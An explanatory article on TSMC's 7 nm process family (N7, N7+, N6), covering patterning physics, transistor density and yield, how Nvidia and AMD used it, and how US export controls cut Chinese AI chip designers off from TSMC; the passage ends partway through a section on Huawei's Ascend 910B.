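# TSMC's 7 nm process family, the Nvidia A100 and Chinese AI chips

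## How TSMC's N7, N7+ and N6 processes work

TSMC's 7 nm family consists mainly of three chip-manufacturing processes, N7, N7+ and N6, which the Taiwanese company brought into production between 2018 and 2020. TSMC used the family to make Nvidia's A100 data-centre processor, many AMD processors and the first large Chinese AI chips. The family later became a benchmark for both US export controls and Chinese attempts to make comparable chips at home.

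TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. It builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer 300 mm across, then saws the wafer into dies, each with one copy of the circuit. A packaged chip may hold one die or several. Each die has a layer of transistors, which are electrical switches, beneath layers of metal wiring numbered from M0 upward. All three processes use FinFETs, transistors in which current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon. The gate, the electrode that switches the current, wraps over the fin on three sides, which gives it better control than it would have over a flat channel.

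A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and "7 nm" is the label of one. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, describes the term as a commercial name that matches no dimension of the transistor. Node names stopped matching dimensions long ago, and gates can be smaller or larger than the name suggests. *IEEE Spectrum*'s article *The Node Is Nonsense* gives 70 nm gates for the "130 nm" node and 26 nm gates for Intel's "22 nm". Pitch, the distance from one gate or wire to the next, is a better guide to what a factory can do. On N7, the gate pitch is 57 nm and the finest wire pitch is 40 nm.

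### The limit of a single exposure

Chipmakers print patterns with light. A scanner projects the image of a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist, a developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch cuts the remaining pattern into the material underneath. The Rayleigh criterion, which ASML, the Dutch maker of scanners, uses to describe its machines, sets how fine the pattern can be:

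half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, and diffraction prevents it from falling below 0.25 for a regular grating of lines. A grating splits light into several beams, and the lens must catch at least two of them to form an image. Finer lines send the beams out at wider angles, which makes them harder to catch.

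Scanners for deep ultraviolet light (DUV) work at a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of them project through a layer of water between lens and wafer, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives their numerical aperture as 1.35, where anything above 1 would be impossible without the water. At the floor of k1 that makes a half-pitch of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, about 36 nm, or a pitch of 71 nm. Real processes need some margin. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, written before N7 went into production, puts the limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm, hence the usual rule of thumb that one immersion exposure can print a pitch of about 80 nm. (TSMC squeezed this to 76 nm on N7, which works out at a k1 of 0.27.)

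Wires at a 40 nm pitch have a half-pitch of 20 nm. To print them in one immersion exposure, TSMC would have needed a k1 of 0.14, which is below the physical floor of 0.25 and so can't be reached with a better resist or mask. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even with the numerical aperture of only 0.33 that EUV scanners had in that period, the same wires need a k1 of 0.49, nearly twice the floor.

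TSMC nevertheless built N7 without EUV, because the machines were not ready when it had to decide. A foundry has to fix its process assumptions roughly two years before production starts. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the scanners need mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses, and for years their light sources were too weak. Semiconductor Engineering reported 80-watt sources in the field when chipmakers wanted 250 watts.

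### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way around the limit is to print half the lines with one mask and the other half, shifted sideways, with a second mask. The weakness of this method is that misalignment makes the gaps between lines uneven. If the scanner places the second pattern 3 nm too far left, the gap to the left of each of its lines shrinks by 3 nm and the gap to the right grows by 3 nm.

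In self-aligned double patterning (SADP) the thickness of a film sets the spacing, and not the position of a second mask. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the sequence:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch, which serve as temporary ridges, or mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of the mandrels, and the floor between them, with a film of even thickness.
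3. A downward etch strips the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing on the sidewalls. What remains are the spacers.
4. A chemically selective etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines at half the pitch.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats steps 2 to 4, using the spacers as the new mandrels. On the test wafers that Pflüger and colleagues studied, the first pass reduced the pitch from the printed 128 nm to 64 nm, and the second reduced it to 32 nm.

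Circuits need more varied patterns than a uniform grating. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One* (Abercrombie, 2015) describes a version for wiring in which the spacers mark the gaps between wires and copper later fills the trenches. It uses two masks, neither of which looks much like the designer's layout. The first carries only some of the wires, drawn longer than they will end up, plus extra shapes that are not in the design, added only so that a spacer forms where a neighbouring wire needs an edge. The second blocks off every place that should have no trench.

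Multiple patterning takes more scanner time. According to *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019), a machine that can process *N* wafers when a layer needs one patterning step can process only *N*/*i* when it needs *i* steps. ASML estimated that a 7 nm process would need 34 lithography steps with immersion alone and 9 with EUV alone, Semiconductor Engineering reported. The EUV figure was an ideal, since TSMC never ran a 7 nm process entirely on EUV.

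Self-alignment also does not completely eliminate alignment errors. The mask that trims or blocks the grating still has to land in the right place, and *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) notes that trimming brings back some of the misplacement that the spacers avoid. Spacers that are etched slightly too long also come out thin, which makes adjacent wires differ in width.

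Quadruple patterning is more sensitive to errors, because an error in the first printing carries through both doublings. If the scanner prints each mandrel 1 nm too wide, the trench beside it is 1 nm too narrow, and in the finished grating one gap is 1 nm too wide and another 1 nm too narrow. Engineers call this 2 nm difference pitchwalk. The average pitch is still correct, so the defect is easy to miss, and Pflüger and colleagues could measure it with X-rays only to within 0.5 to 2 nm. If the grating is the template for transistor fins, small differences in spacing can cause large differences in etch depth.

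### N7

N7 entered volume production in the second quarter of 2018, using 193 nm immersion light for its finest layers and no EUV. TSMC could therefore make 7 nm chips on the kind of scanner it already owned, but production took longer and cost more (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*).

The pitches below come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm, And The Snapdragon 855 DTCO*. They are used in shipping chips such as Apple's A12 and are slightly looser than those TSMC had reported at a conference. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

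| Layer | Pitch on N7 | Patterning | Pitch the scanner has to print |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fins | 30 nm | SAQP | 120 nm |
| Gates | 57 nm | SADP | 114 nm |
| Wiring, M0 to M4 | 40 nm | SADP | 80 nm |
| Wiring, M5 to M9 | 76 nm | Single exposure | 76 nm |
| Wiring, M10 | 124 nm | Single exposure | 124 nm |
| Wiring, M11 and M12 | 720 nm | Single exposure | 720 nm |

TSMC stopped at a 40 nm wire pitch for M0 to M4 because the mandrels at that pitch are at the limit of what one exposure can print. Much finer wires would have needed quadruple patterning on all five layers. Between its 10 nm process and N7, TSMC therefore cut the wire pitch only from 42 to 40 nm, while it cut the gate pitch from 66 to 57 nm.

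Sources differ on the fin pitch. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) give 33 nm as the usual figure for N7 and measured 34 nm on an N6 chip. The patterning method is the same either way, because double patterning would need mandrels at a pitch of 60 to 68 nm, which is too fine for one exposure.

Designers usually work with standard cells, ready-made blocks of fixed height that tile in rows, rather than placing transistors one by one. N7's dense cells are 240 nm tall. Its high-performance cells are 300 nm tall and have a wider gate pitch of 64 nm. Qualcomm found that on its own chip, the high-performance cells delivered 10 to 13% more drive current but leaked slightly more.

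To compare processes, most analysts count transistors in such cells. Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, set out the usual formula, which combines a very simple cell with a complicated one:

density = 0.6 × (NAND2 transistors / NAND2 area) + 0.4 × (scan flip-flop transistors / scan flip-flop area)

A NAND2 is a logic gate with two inputs and four transistors. A scan flip-flop stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing. Bohr's formula weights the two to reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design, and gives a density in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). He argued against dividing a whole chip's transistor count by its area, because the result depends on how much cache the designer chose and how fast the chip has to run. He also wanted the size of memory cells reported separately (N7's densest takes up 0.027 square micrometres).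 Bohr had a stake in the proposal, since he was a senior fellow at Intel, whose rival process was about 10% denser than N7 by WikiChip Fuse's estimate. Ahmad and Wagner also use the formula and consider it the best available for comparing processes.

By this measure, WikiChip Fuse puts N7 at 91.2 MTr/mm² with dense cells and about 65 MTr/mm² with high-performance ones. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains that cells are built up from a unit of area equal to gate pitch times cell height. This unit is 1.4 times as large for high-performance cells (64 nm × 300 nm) as for dense ones (57 nm × 240 nm), which accounts for the entire difference in density.

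In its annual report for 2018, TSMC stated that N7 was about 35% faster than its 16 nm process or used about 65% less power, with more than three times the logic density. A designer can choose the speed gain, the power saving or a mixture, but not both in full. TSMC's current product page gives lower figures of up to 30% more speed, 55% less power and three times the density. In 2019 the company added N7P, a tuned version with the same design rules and still no EUV, which offered about 7% more speed or 10% less power.

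### N7+

N7+ followed in the second quarter of 2019 and was the first commercial foundry process to use EUV. TSMC used EUV for up to four layers and kept DUV for the rest.

The number of EUV layers is better documented than their identity. WikiChip calls them "critical" layers. Semiconductor Engineering had earlier reported that chipmakers planned to keep using immersion lithography at this node for the long parallel lines, which it prints well. They would use EUV for the cuts that divide those lines into separate pieces and for the vias, the small vertical connections between wiring layers, because cuts and vias needed the most masks with immersion. TSMC probably did something close to this, but the evidence from cross-sections is not conclusive. Ahmad and Wagner, who imaged the wiring of the later N6, declined to assign EUV to any particular layer.

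N7+ used EUV on only four layers because on most others it would have cost more than it saved. An Intel lithography director told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV had to replace at least three immersion masks, plus other process steps, before it paid for itself. TSMC's head of technology development said in a talk that one EUV exposure could replace four immersion layers (McLellan, 2018, *TSMC Technology Symposium 2018*). If that held for all four EUV layers, N7+ would avoid sixteen immersion exposures.

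In October 2019, TSMC (2019) announced that N7+ chips were reaching the market in high volume. It reported 15 to 20% more density than N7, lower power consumption and a similar yield (the share of dies on a wafer that work). By then, the light sources ran at more than 250 watts in daily operation.

To move a finished N7 design to N7+, a customer had to lay out the chip and validate it again, along with any circuit blocks licensed from other firms. The two processes had different design rules, which set the permitted widths, spacings and positions of a chip's features. N7+ had a tighter metal pitch and a new library of single-fin cells, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Tapes out First 5nm Chip, Outlines Packaging Techniques*. Ahmad and Wagner add that N7+ fitted three M1 wires to every two gates, where N6 has one wire per gate. Cells drawn for one grid do not line up with another. In 2017, TSMC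 had outlined a relatively simple port from N7 to N7+, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Updates its Silicon Menu*.

Sources disagree on how many customers accepted those terms. Ahmad and Wagner call Huawei "the only customer" on N7+. TSMC's October 2019 release attributes demand to "multiple customers". *TSMC: N7+ EUV Process Technology in High Volume* (Shilov, 2019) also refers to more than one customer but names one product, the Kirin 990 5G phone processor from Huawei's design arm HiSilicon. AMD seemed for a while to be another possible customer because its roadmaps used the label "7nm+". In March 2020 AMD explained that the plus sign had meant only an improvement on N7 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Sheds Light on the Missing "+" in "7nm" for Zen 3*, 2020), but it did not rule out N7+.

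TSMC knew its own orders, but it also had a reason to make a new process sound popular, and it didn't name any customers. SemiAnalysis says in passing that Huawei was the only customer, but gives no evidence. Huawei was clearly the main customer, but the public record doesn't show that it was the only one.

### N6

TSMC announced N6 in April 2019, while N7+ was still in trial production. TSMC (2019) promised 18% more logic density than N7, about the same gain as N7+ offered, with design rules fully compatible with N7's. Trial production of N6 began in the first quarter of 2020, and customers' products were in volume production by the end of the year.

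N6 uses EUV for up to five layers, one more than N7+, but for a different purpose. In its annual report for 2020, TSMC says that replacing immersion layers with EUV improves yield and shortens production, and it attributes the extra density to a new standard cell. The company's product page describes two options for customers. They can re-release an existing N7 design with little effort, which keeps the die the same size but improves yield because the process is simpler and uses fewer masks. Or they can make a new design with the denser cells, which also shrinks the die. The 18% density gain applies only to new designs.

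Even so, moving to N6 was a far easier decision than moving to N7+. Engineers could keep their design tools, licensed blocks and most of what they had learned on N7, and could choose how much new work to do for each product. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that most N7 customers would move to N6, and *TSMC: Most 7nm Clients Will Transition to 6nm* (Shilov, 2019) reported that the company expected them to skip N7+. By the end of 2020, TSMC had received more than 20 finished N6 designs and still expected most N7 customers to follow.

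Measurements of the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on N6, support the 18% density increase. Ahmad and Wagner cut the chip open to get a benchmark for the Chinese foundry SMIC's latest process. They found a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, both identical to N7's, and calculated a density of 107.7 MTr/mm², 18% above N7's 91.2. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Announces 6-Nanometer Process* had earlier estimated 114.2, assuming a gate pitch of 54 nm.

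Because the pitches are unchanged, the density gain must come from the cell layout. One feature Ahmad and Wagner found on N6 is the single diffusion break, an insulating gap between neighbouring cells that takes up one gate pitch instead of the two in older layouts. A NAND2 has two gate lines, so it is three gate pitches wide with a single break and four with a double break. At N6's dimensions, the single break raises the NAND2's density from 73 to 97 MTr/mm². After the 0.6 weighting, this adds nearly 15 MTr/mm² to the overall figure, which would be most of the difference between N7 and N6 if N7's dense cells used the double break.

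## What N7 made possible in the Nvidia A100 and AMD's processors

N7 fitted far more transistors into a given area than its predecessors, but it cost much more per square millimetre. The American chip designers Nvidia and AMD responded in opposite ways. Nvidia made a single die almost as large as a lithography scanner can print, while AMD divided its server processors into small dies and used N7 for only some of them.

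### The A100

Nvidia announced the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, in May 2020. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, but a GPU does thousands of calculations in parallel, which also suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training and running neural networks. The table compares the A100 with its predecessor, the V100, using figures from NVIDIA (2020). The densities are transistor counts divided by area.

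| | V100 | A100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC process | 12 nm | N7 |
| Die area | 815 mm² | 826 mm² |
| Transistors | 21.1 billion | 54.2 billion |
| Average density | 26 MTr/mm² | 66 MTr/mm² |
| Processor blocks in use | 80 | 108 |
| Level 2 cache | 6 MB | 40 MB |
| Peak clock speed | 1,530 MHz | 1,410 MHz |
| Dense 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 125 teraflops | 312 teraflops |
| Power | 300 W | 400 W |

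The two dies are nearly the same size because neither could be much bigger. A scanner exposes one rectangular field of the wafer at a time, and a die normally has to fit inside that field. Engineers call the maximum size the reticle limit, after another word for the mask. Loh and Swaminathan put it at 800 to 900 mm² in *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*. The V100 was already about that large, so almost all of the A100's extra transistors had to come from higher density.

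The A100's die, which Nvidia calls GA100, has a density of 66 MTr/mm², well below the 91.2 MTr/mm² of N7's dense standard cells. The cell figure assumes cells packed edge to edge, but a real layout leaves gaps to keep the wiring from getting too crowded. Fast circuits may also need N7's high-performance cells, which reach only about 65 MTr/mm², although Nvidia has not published its mix of cells. Some of the die isn't made of standard cells, including the circuits that send signals to memory and other GPUs, which are partly analog and need large transistors.

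Those circuits also gain little from a new process. Swaminathan (2022) notes in *The next frontier* that analog circuits shrink far less than logic from one node to the next, and that SRAM, the memory used for on-chip caches, also lags. This helps explain why Nvidia's density rose only 2.5 times. By comparison, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* (2019) gives a 3.3-fold gain in logic density over TSMC's 16 nm process, of which the V100's 12 nm process is a refinement. Cache is still fairly dense, however. A 41 mm² cache die that AMD later made on TSMC's 7 nm technology has a density of 86 MTr/mm² or more, calculated at six transistors per bit.

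The biggest gain in performance came from the tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices and add up the results. The A100 has fewer of them than the V100 (432 against 640), but each does four times as much work per clock cycle. The cores sit in identical processor blocks, or streaming multiprocessors, and each A100 block completes 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle. Counting a multiply-add as two operations gives the headline figure:

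108 blocks × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 GHz ≈ 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraflops)

This figure is for 16-bit numbers and "dense" matrices. Nvidia also advertises 624 teraflops for matrices in which two of every four values are zero, because the hardware can skip the zeros. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the tensor cores, rose by only a quarter. The A100's throughput and its 600 GB/s total bandwidth to other GPUs put it above the US export thresholds of October 2022.

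Clock speed fell by 8%, so it contributed nothing to the improvement. Nvidia evidently used N7 mainly to reduce the power per circuit, which let it run more circuits at once. Matrix arithmetic per watt rose by a factor of about 1.9, though some of that gain came from the new tensor cores rather than N7.

Nvidia engineer Jack Choquette told a chip conference that the company could not simply scale up the V100, because the level 2 cache would not have delivered data fast enough for all this arithmetic (notes on the talk in Cutress (2020), *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog*). Nvidia therefore enlarged the cache and split it in two, so that each half is close to the blocks it serves, and got 2.3 times the bandwidth. At six transistors per bit, the extra 34 MB takes about 1.7 billion transistors, or 5% of the 33 billion that Nvidia added.

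### How many A100 dies work

A speck of dust or a misprinted feature can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The first step in estimating yield is to count how many dies fit on a round wafer:

dies ≈ π × r² / A − π × d / √(2A)

Here *r* and *d* are the wafer's radius and diameter, and *A* is the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For GA100 on a 300 mm wafer, the result is 85.6 − 23.2, or about 62.

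The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random:

yield = exp(−A × D)

*D* is the number of defects per unit of area, so *A* × *D* is the average number per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports that N7 had 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. GA100 measures 8.26 cm², which gives an average of 0.74 defects per die and a yield of 48%, or about 30 flawless dies per wafer. Cutress considers a process usually good below 0.5 defects per square centimetre, but at 0.5 the yield would be under 2%, or one die per wafer. A die this large was practical only because N7 already had far fewer defects than that.

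The estimate is rough. WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC tracked defects separately for mobile chips and for high-performance dies of 250 mm² or more, and it isn't clear which group the 0.09 figure covers. N7 may also have improved before Nvidia started production. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects. Loh and Swaminathan present another textbook formula, 1 / (1 + A × D)^N, which gives a yield of 57% when *N* = 1.

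Nvidia can sell many of the flawed dies too. GA100 has 128 processor blocks, but the A100 uses only 108 of them. Because the blocks are identical, Nvidia can switch off a faulty one without changing how the chip works. The blocks form eight clusters of 16. The A100 leaves out one whole cluster and two pairs of blocks from the other seven. It also uses only five of the six memory stacks the die can support.

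In the random-defect model, 99% of dies have three defects or fewer. The A100 can tolerate any three that fall in processor blocks, since Nvidia can turn off one whole cluster and a pair of blocks in each of two others. Defects elsewhere are harder to work around. If the blocks covered 60% of the die, a purely illustrative figure, turning off defective ones would raise the share of usable dies from 48% to about 74%.

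Twenty spare blocks seem to be more than random defects alone would require. Nvidia does not explain the number in its post. A large reserve also lets a manufacturer switch off blocks that work but are slow or leak too much current, and running fewer blocks keeps total power down.

### AMD's small dies

AMD's second-generation EPYC server processor, released in 2019, has up to 64 cores of the Zen 2 design, each of which can run programs independently. AMD spread the cores over eight N7 dies, which it calls chiplets, with eight cores on each. The chiplets surround a larger die that connects them to memory and the rest of the computer. AnandTech gives the area of each chiplet as 74 mm².

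The table applies the same two formulas to the chiplet and to a hypothetical N7 die with eight times its area, both at 0.09 defects per square centimetre.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Flawless dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zen 2 chiplet | 74 mm² | 878 | 94% | 821 |
| Eight chiplets as one die | 592 mm² | 92 | 59% | 54 |
| GA100 | 826 mm² | 62 | 48% | 30 |

A wafer of chiplets supplies enough for 102 processors with 64 cores each, while a wafer of hypothetical single-die processors would supply 54. Most of the difference comes from the chiplets' higher yield, and the rest from the silicon that large dies waste at the wafer's edge. AMD could have recovered some of the loss by disabling faulty cores, as it does when it uses the same eight-core chiplets in six-core Ryzen desktop processors. But the comparison also omits the memory and input/output circuits, which would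 have made the single die even larger.

Those circuits gave AMD a second reason to split the processor. Edwards (2020), in *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors*, reports a talk in which AMD's Samuel Naffziger said that 7 nm silicon cost almost twice as much per square millimetre as 14 nm silicon. On the dies of the first EPYC generation, the cores took up only 56% of the area. Much of the remainder was memory and input/output circuitry, which would have gained little from N7. AMD moved it to the central die on an older process, and cores then made up 86% of each chiplet. (Loh and Swaminathan describe the central die as 12 nm. AnandTech's *AMD Zen 2 Microarchitecture Analysis* specifies 14 nm for servers and 12 nm for desktops, both from the foundry GlobalFoundries.)

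The parts that did move to N7 shrank a lot. A group of four cores with its cache took up about 60 mm² on 12 nm but 31.3 mm² on N7, even though AMD had doubled the level 3 cache from 8 to 16 MB.

AMD calculated that a 64-core processor could not be made on one 7 nm die, and that a 48-core one would have cost twice as much as the chiplet version. Even with 16 cores, the chiplet version cost only about 60% as much as a single die. Black (2021), in *Enabling the Transition to Heterogeneous Integration*, labels these comparisons as internal estimates, and AMD was promoting the design, but yield calculations also favour chiplets. Before N7, AMD had estimated that the four 14 nm dies of the first EPYC cost 59% as much as one 777 mm² die would have, despite using 10% more silicon, according to The Next Platform.

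Splitting a processor has drawbacks. Signals between dies are slower and use more power than signals within one, each die needs its own interface and test circuits, and AMD (2024) acknowledges that packaging problems can lower the finished product's yield. These drawbacks are acceptable in server processors because, as Swaminathan notes, their cores need relatively modest bandwidth. Links across an ordinary package carry a few tens of gigabytes per second. The A100 exchanges 1,555 GB/s with its memory alone, so dividing it in the same way would have been far harder. This probably explains much of why AMD split its processors and Nvidia did not split the A100.

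AMD kept the approach for its next design, Zen 3, with an 81 mm² chiplet that TSMC also made at 7 nm. In some models, AMD bonded the 41 mm² cache die on top of the chiplet, which increased the level 3 cache from 32 to 96 MB and added only four clock cycles of delay.

### AMD's accelerators

AMD also used the family for its Instinct accelerators, which compete with Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. In November 2018, AMD (2018) announced the MI60 and MI50 as the world's first 7 nm data-centre GPUs. Both use the Vega 20 die, which TSMC made (Feldman, 2018, *AMD Introduces First 7nm Datacenter GPUs*). According to HotHardware's *AMD Announces Radeon Instinct MI60* (2018), the die has 13.2 billion transistors on 331 mm², or 40 MTr/mm². GA100 is 1.6 times as dense on the same process generation, which supports Bohr's objection to judging a process by whole-chip transistor counts.

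The MI100 followed in 2020 with 25.6 billion transistors, still on one 7 nm compute die. For the MI250X of 2021, AMD switched to N6 and used two compute dies with up to 58 billion transistors in total. Small silicon bridges connected the dies to eight stacks of memory at much higher bandwidth than ordinary package wiring allows.

Starting with the MI300 in 2023, AMD made the compute dies on newer processes and used N6 for the base dies underneath, which handle memory and communication. N6 now filled the role that 14 nm had in EPYC. When the compute dies moved to 3 nm in the MI350, the base dies stayed on N6 because AMD saw few benefits in making them on a smaller process, ServeTheHome reports. AMD also disables blocks to raise yield, as Nvidia can with GA100. Each MI350 compute die has 36 compute units, four of which are spares, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X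 AI GPUs*. The latest generation no longer uses N6, and AMD lists only 2 nm and 3 nm processes for it.

### The 7 nm share of TSMC's revenue

In the first quarter of 2019, less than a year after N7 entered volume production, 7 nm made up 22% of TSMC's wafer revenue. The share peaked at 36% in the second quarter of 2020. That summer TSMC announced that it had made a billion good 7 nm chips and called the ramp to high volume its fastest ever (Lilly, in *Achievement Unlocked*).

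Newer processes then took over the most advanced products. The 7 nm share fell from 14% in the third quarter of 2025 (AZ Big Media, *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*, 2025) to 11% in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) and 10% in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Yicai, 2026).

7 nm's share of revenue has fallen more steeply than its actual revenue, because TSMC has grown so much. TSMC's revenue in that quarter was $46.7 billion, so 7 nm brought in somewhat less than $4.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2019, TSMC (2019) reported $9.4 billion from all its processes.

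## How Chinese AI chips used TSMC's 7 nm processes and lost access

Until 2020, Chinese chip designers could order from TSMC on much the same terms as Nvidia and AMD. The US could restrict those sales from Taiwan because TSMC depended on American equipment and software. The first restrictions applied to particular companies, whatever chips they ordered. From 2022 the US also restricted chips above a certain performance, and from 2025 it required foundries to treat almost any advanced chip from an unvetted designer as a possible AI chip.

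### Huawei's Ascend 910

In August 2019 Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, launched the Ascend 910, a processor for training neural networks. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, developed it, and TSMC made the 456 mm² compute die on N7+. A separate die handles input and output, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the compute die supply it with data. Huawei gave the chip's peak speed as 256 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia announced the A100, with a peak of 312 teraflops, nine months later.

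The US Commerce Department had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Organisations on the list may not receive controlled items without a licence, but for goods made outside the United States, this restriction applied mainly to those with more than 25% American content by value. TSMC concluded that its chips fell below that level and kept delivering them.

In May 2020 the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule puts a foreign-made product under US control if it was made with American technology or equipment, however little American content it has. The 2020 version applied to chips that Huawei had designed and a foundry made with certain American tools, which every advanced foundry used. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and had 120 days to deliver what was already in production,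 so supply ended in mid-September 2020. BIS had already extended the rule in August to chips designed by other companies, which prevented Huawei from simply buying a substitute.

Performance played no part in this. Huawei lost its phone processors along with the Ascend, including the Kirin 990 5G.

### Phytium

The effect of being added to the US Entity List depended on which rules applied to the listing. In April 2021, BIS added Phytium, a Chinese designer of general-purpose processors for servers and supercomputers, and six supercomputing organisations to the list (BIS, 2021). This came shortly after *The Washington Post* reported that a Chinese military research centre used Phytium's chips. Unlike Huawei, Phytium was not subject to a foreign direct product rule. A person quoted in Caixin Global's *US adds 7 Chinese supercomputing companies to export ban list* (2021) said the listing would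 not stop Phytium from buying from TSMC.

Within a week, Feng and Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post*, citing one unnamed person, that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium anyway. TSMC would still complete orders it had accepted before the listing, according to Lokmat Times' *After US restricts trade with Beijing, Taiwan's TSMC suspends orders* (2021). The two accounts are compatible, since TSMC could turn down business that the law still allowed.

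The halt probably blocked Phytium's future 7 nm chips rather than any it was already selling. Its main server processors at the time, the FT-2000+/64 and the Tengyun S2500, used TSMC's 16 nm process. Phytium had planned to sell 7 nm and 5 nm chips by the end of 2021, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm After Report Claimed It Supplied TSMC’s Chips*. Phytium's case is therefore weak evidence about AI chips on N7. In October 2022 BIS placed Phytium and other listed supercomputing organisations under a separate foreign direct product rule, so TSMC then needed a licence to supply them.

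### Biren and the thresholds of October 2022

The Shanghai start-up Biren was not on any US trade restriction list when it announced its BR100 GPU in August 2022. TSMC made the 77-billion-transistor chip at 7 nm, according to Peddie's *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*. At the A100's average density, that many transistors would take up nearly 1,200 mm², far more than a scanner can print as one die. Biren split them between two dies and joined these with CoWoS, a TSMC packaging method that sets chips side by side on a piece of silicon that wires them together. A smaller model, the BR104, used one die.

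Two months later, on 7 October, BIS introduced controls based on what a chip can do. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary working memory.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits puts different number formats on one scale. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the product is 4,992 for both. The Biren speeds in the table are the company's own peak figures.

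| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Multiplied by 16 | Links to other chips | Meets both conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| BR100 as announced | 1,024 | 16,384 | 640 GB/s | Yes |
| BR100 as reportedly changed | 1,024 | 16,384 | 576 GB/s | No |
| BR104 | 512 | 8,192 | 384 GB/s | Disputable |

Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had links between GPUs that were a third slower, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slower links matter when a company trains one large model on many GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange results. For work that fits on a single GPU, the A800 was as fast as the A100.

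Whether the BR104 needed a licence depended on an inactive connection on its die. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* counts 256 GB/s on Biren's own links and 128 GB/s on a standard interface, for a total of 384 GB/s. The die also has an 896 GB/s connection, which links it to the second die in a BR100 but is inactive in the BR104. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so if Biren could switch the connection back on, the total was 1,280 GB/s and the chip needed a licence.

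Early reports said TSMC and Biren had both concluded that Biren's chips were below the threshold, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip*. Bloomberg then reported, in a story carried by SCMP as *TSMC said to suspend production for Chinese chip start-up Biren*, that TSMC had halted production without having decided whether the chips exceeded the threshold. Bloomberg's source linked the halt to information that Biren's products outperformed the A100. TSMC had good reason to stop before deciding, because a wrong guess risked a penalty and turning away one start-up would cost it little.

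Biren tried to avoid the restrictions by redesigning its chip. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2022 that the company had lowered the BR100's stated transfer rate from 640 to 576 GB/s, just under the limit. TechPowerUp's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Technology Loses its Co-Founder* also describes a reduction in transfer rates and reports that Biren cut a third of its staff soon after losing access to TSMC.

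In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on transfer rate because it had found that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so the A800 needed one too. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the die. Data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 came under the strictest control if their density was 5.92 or more. The A100's density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.04, so designers could no longer avoid the controls by splitting an A100-class die into smaller ones. At the same time, BIS put Biren on the Entity List under a foreign direct product rule that applied whatever the transfer rate of its chips.

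### Sophgo and the TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

By 2023 Huawei was selling the 910B, a successor to the Ascend 910. Press and industry reports generally attributed it to SMIC, the Chinese foundry, because Huawei had no legal access to TSMC. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart at least one of Huawei's accelerators and found a 910B die made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024).

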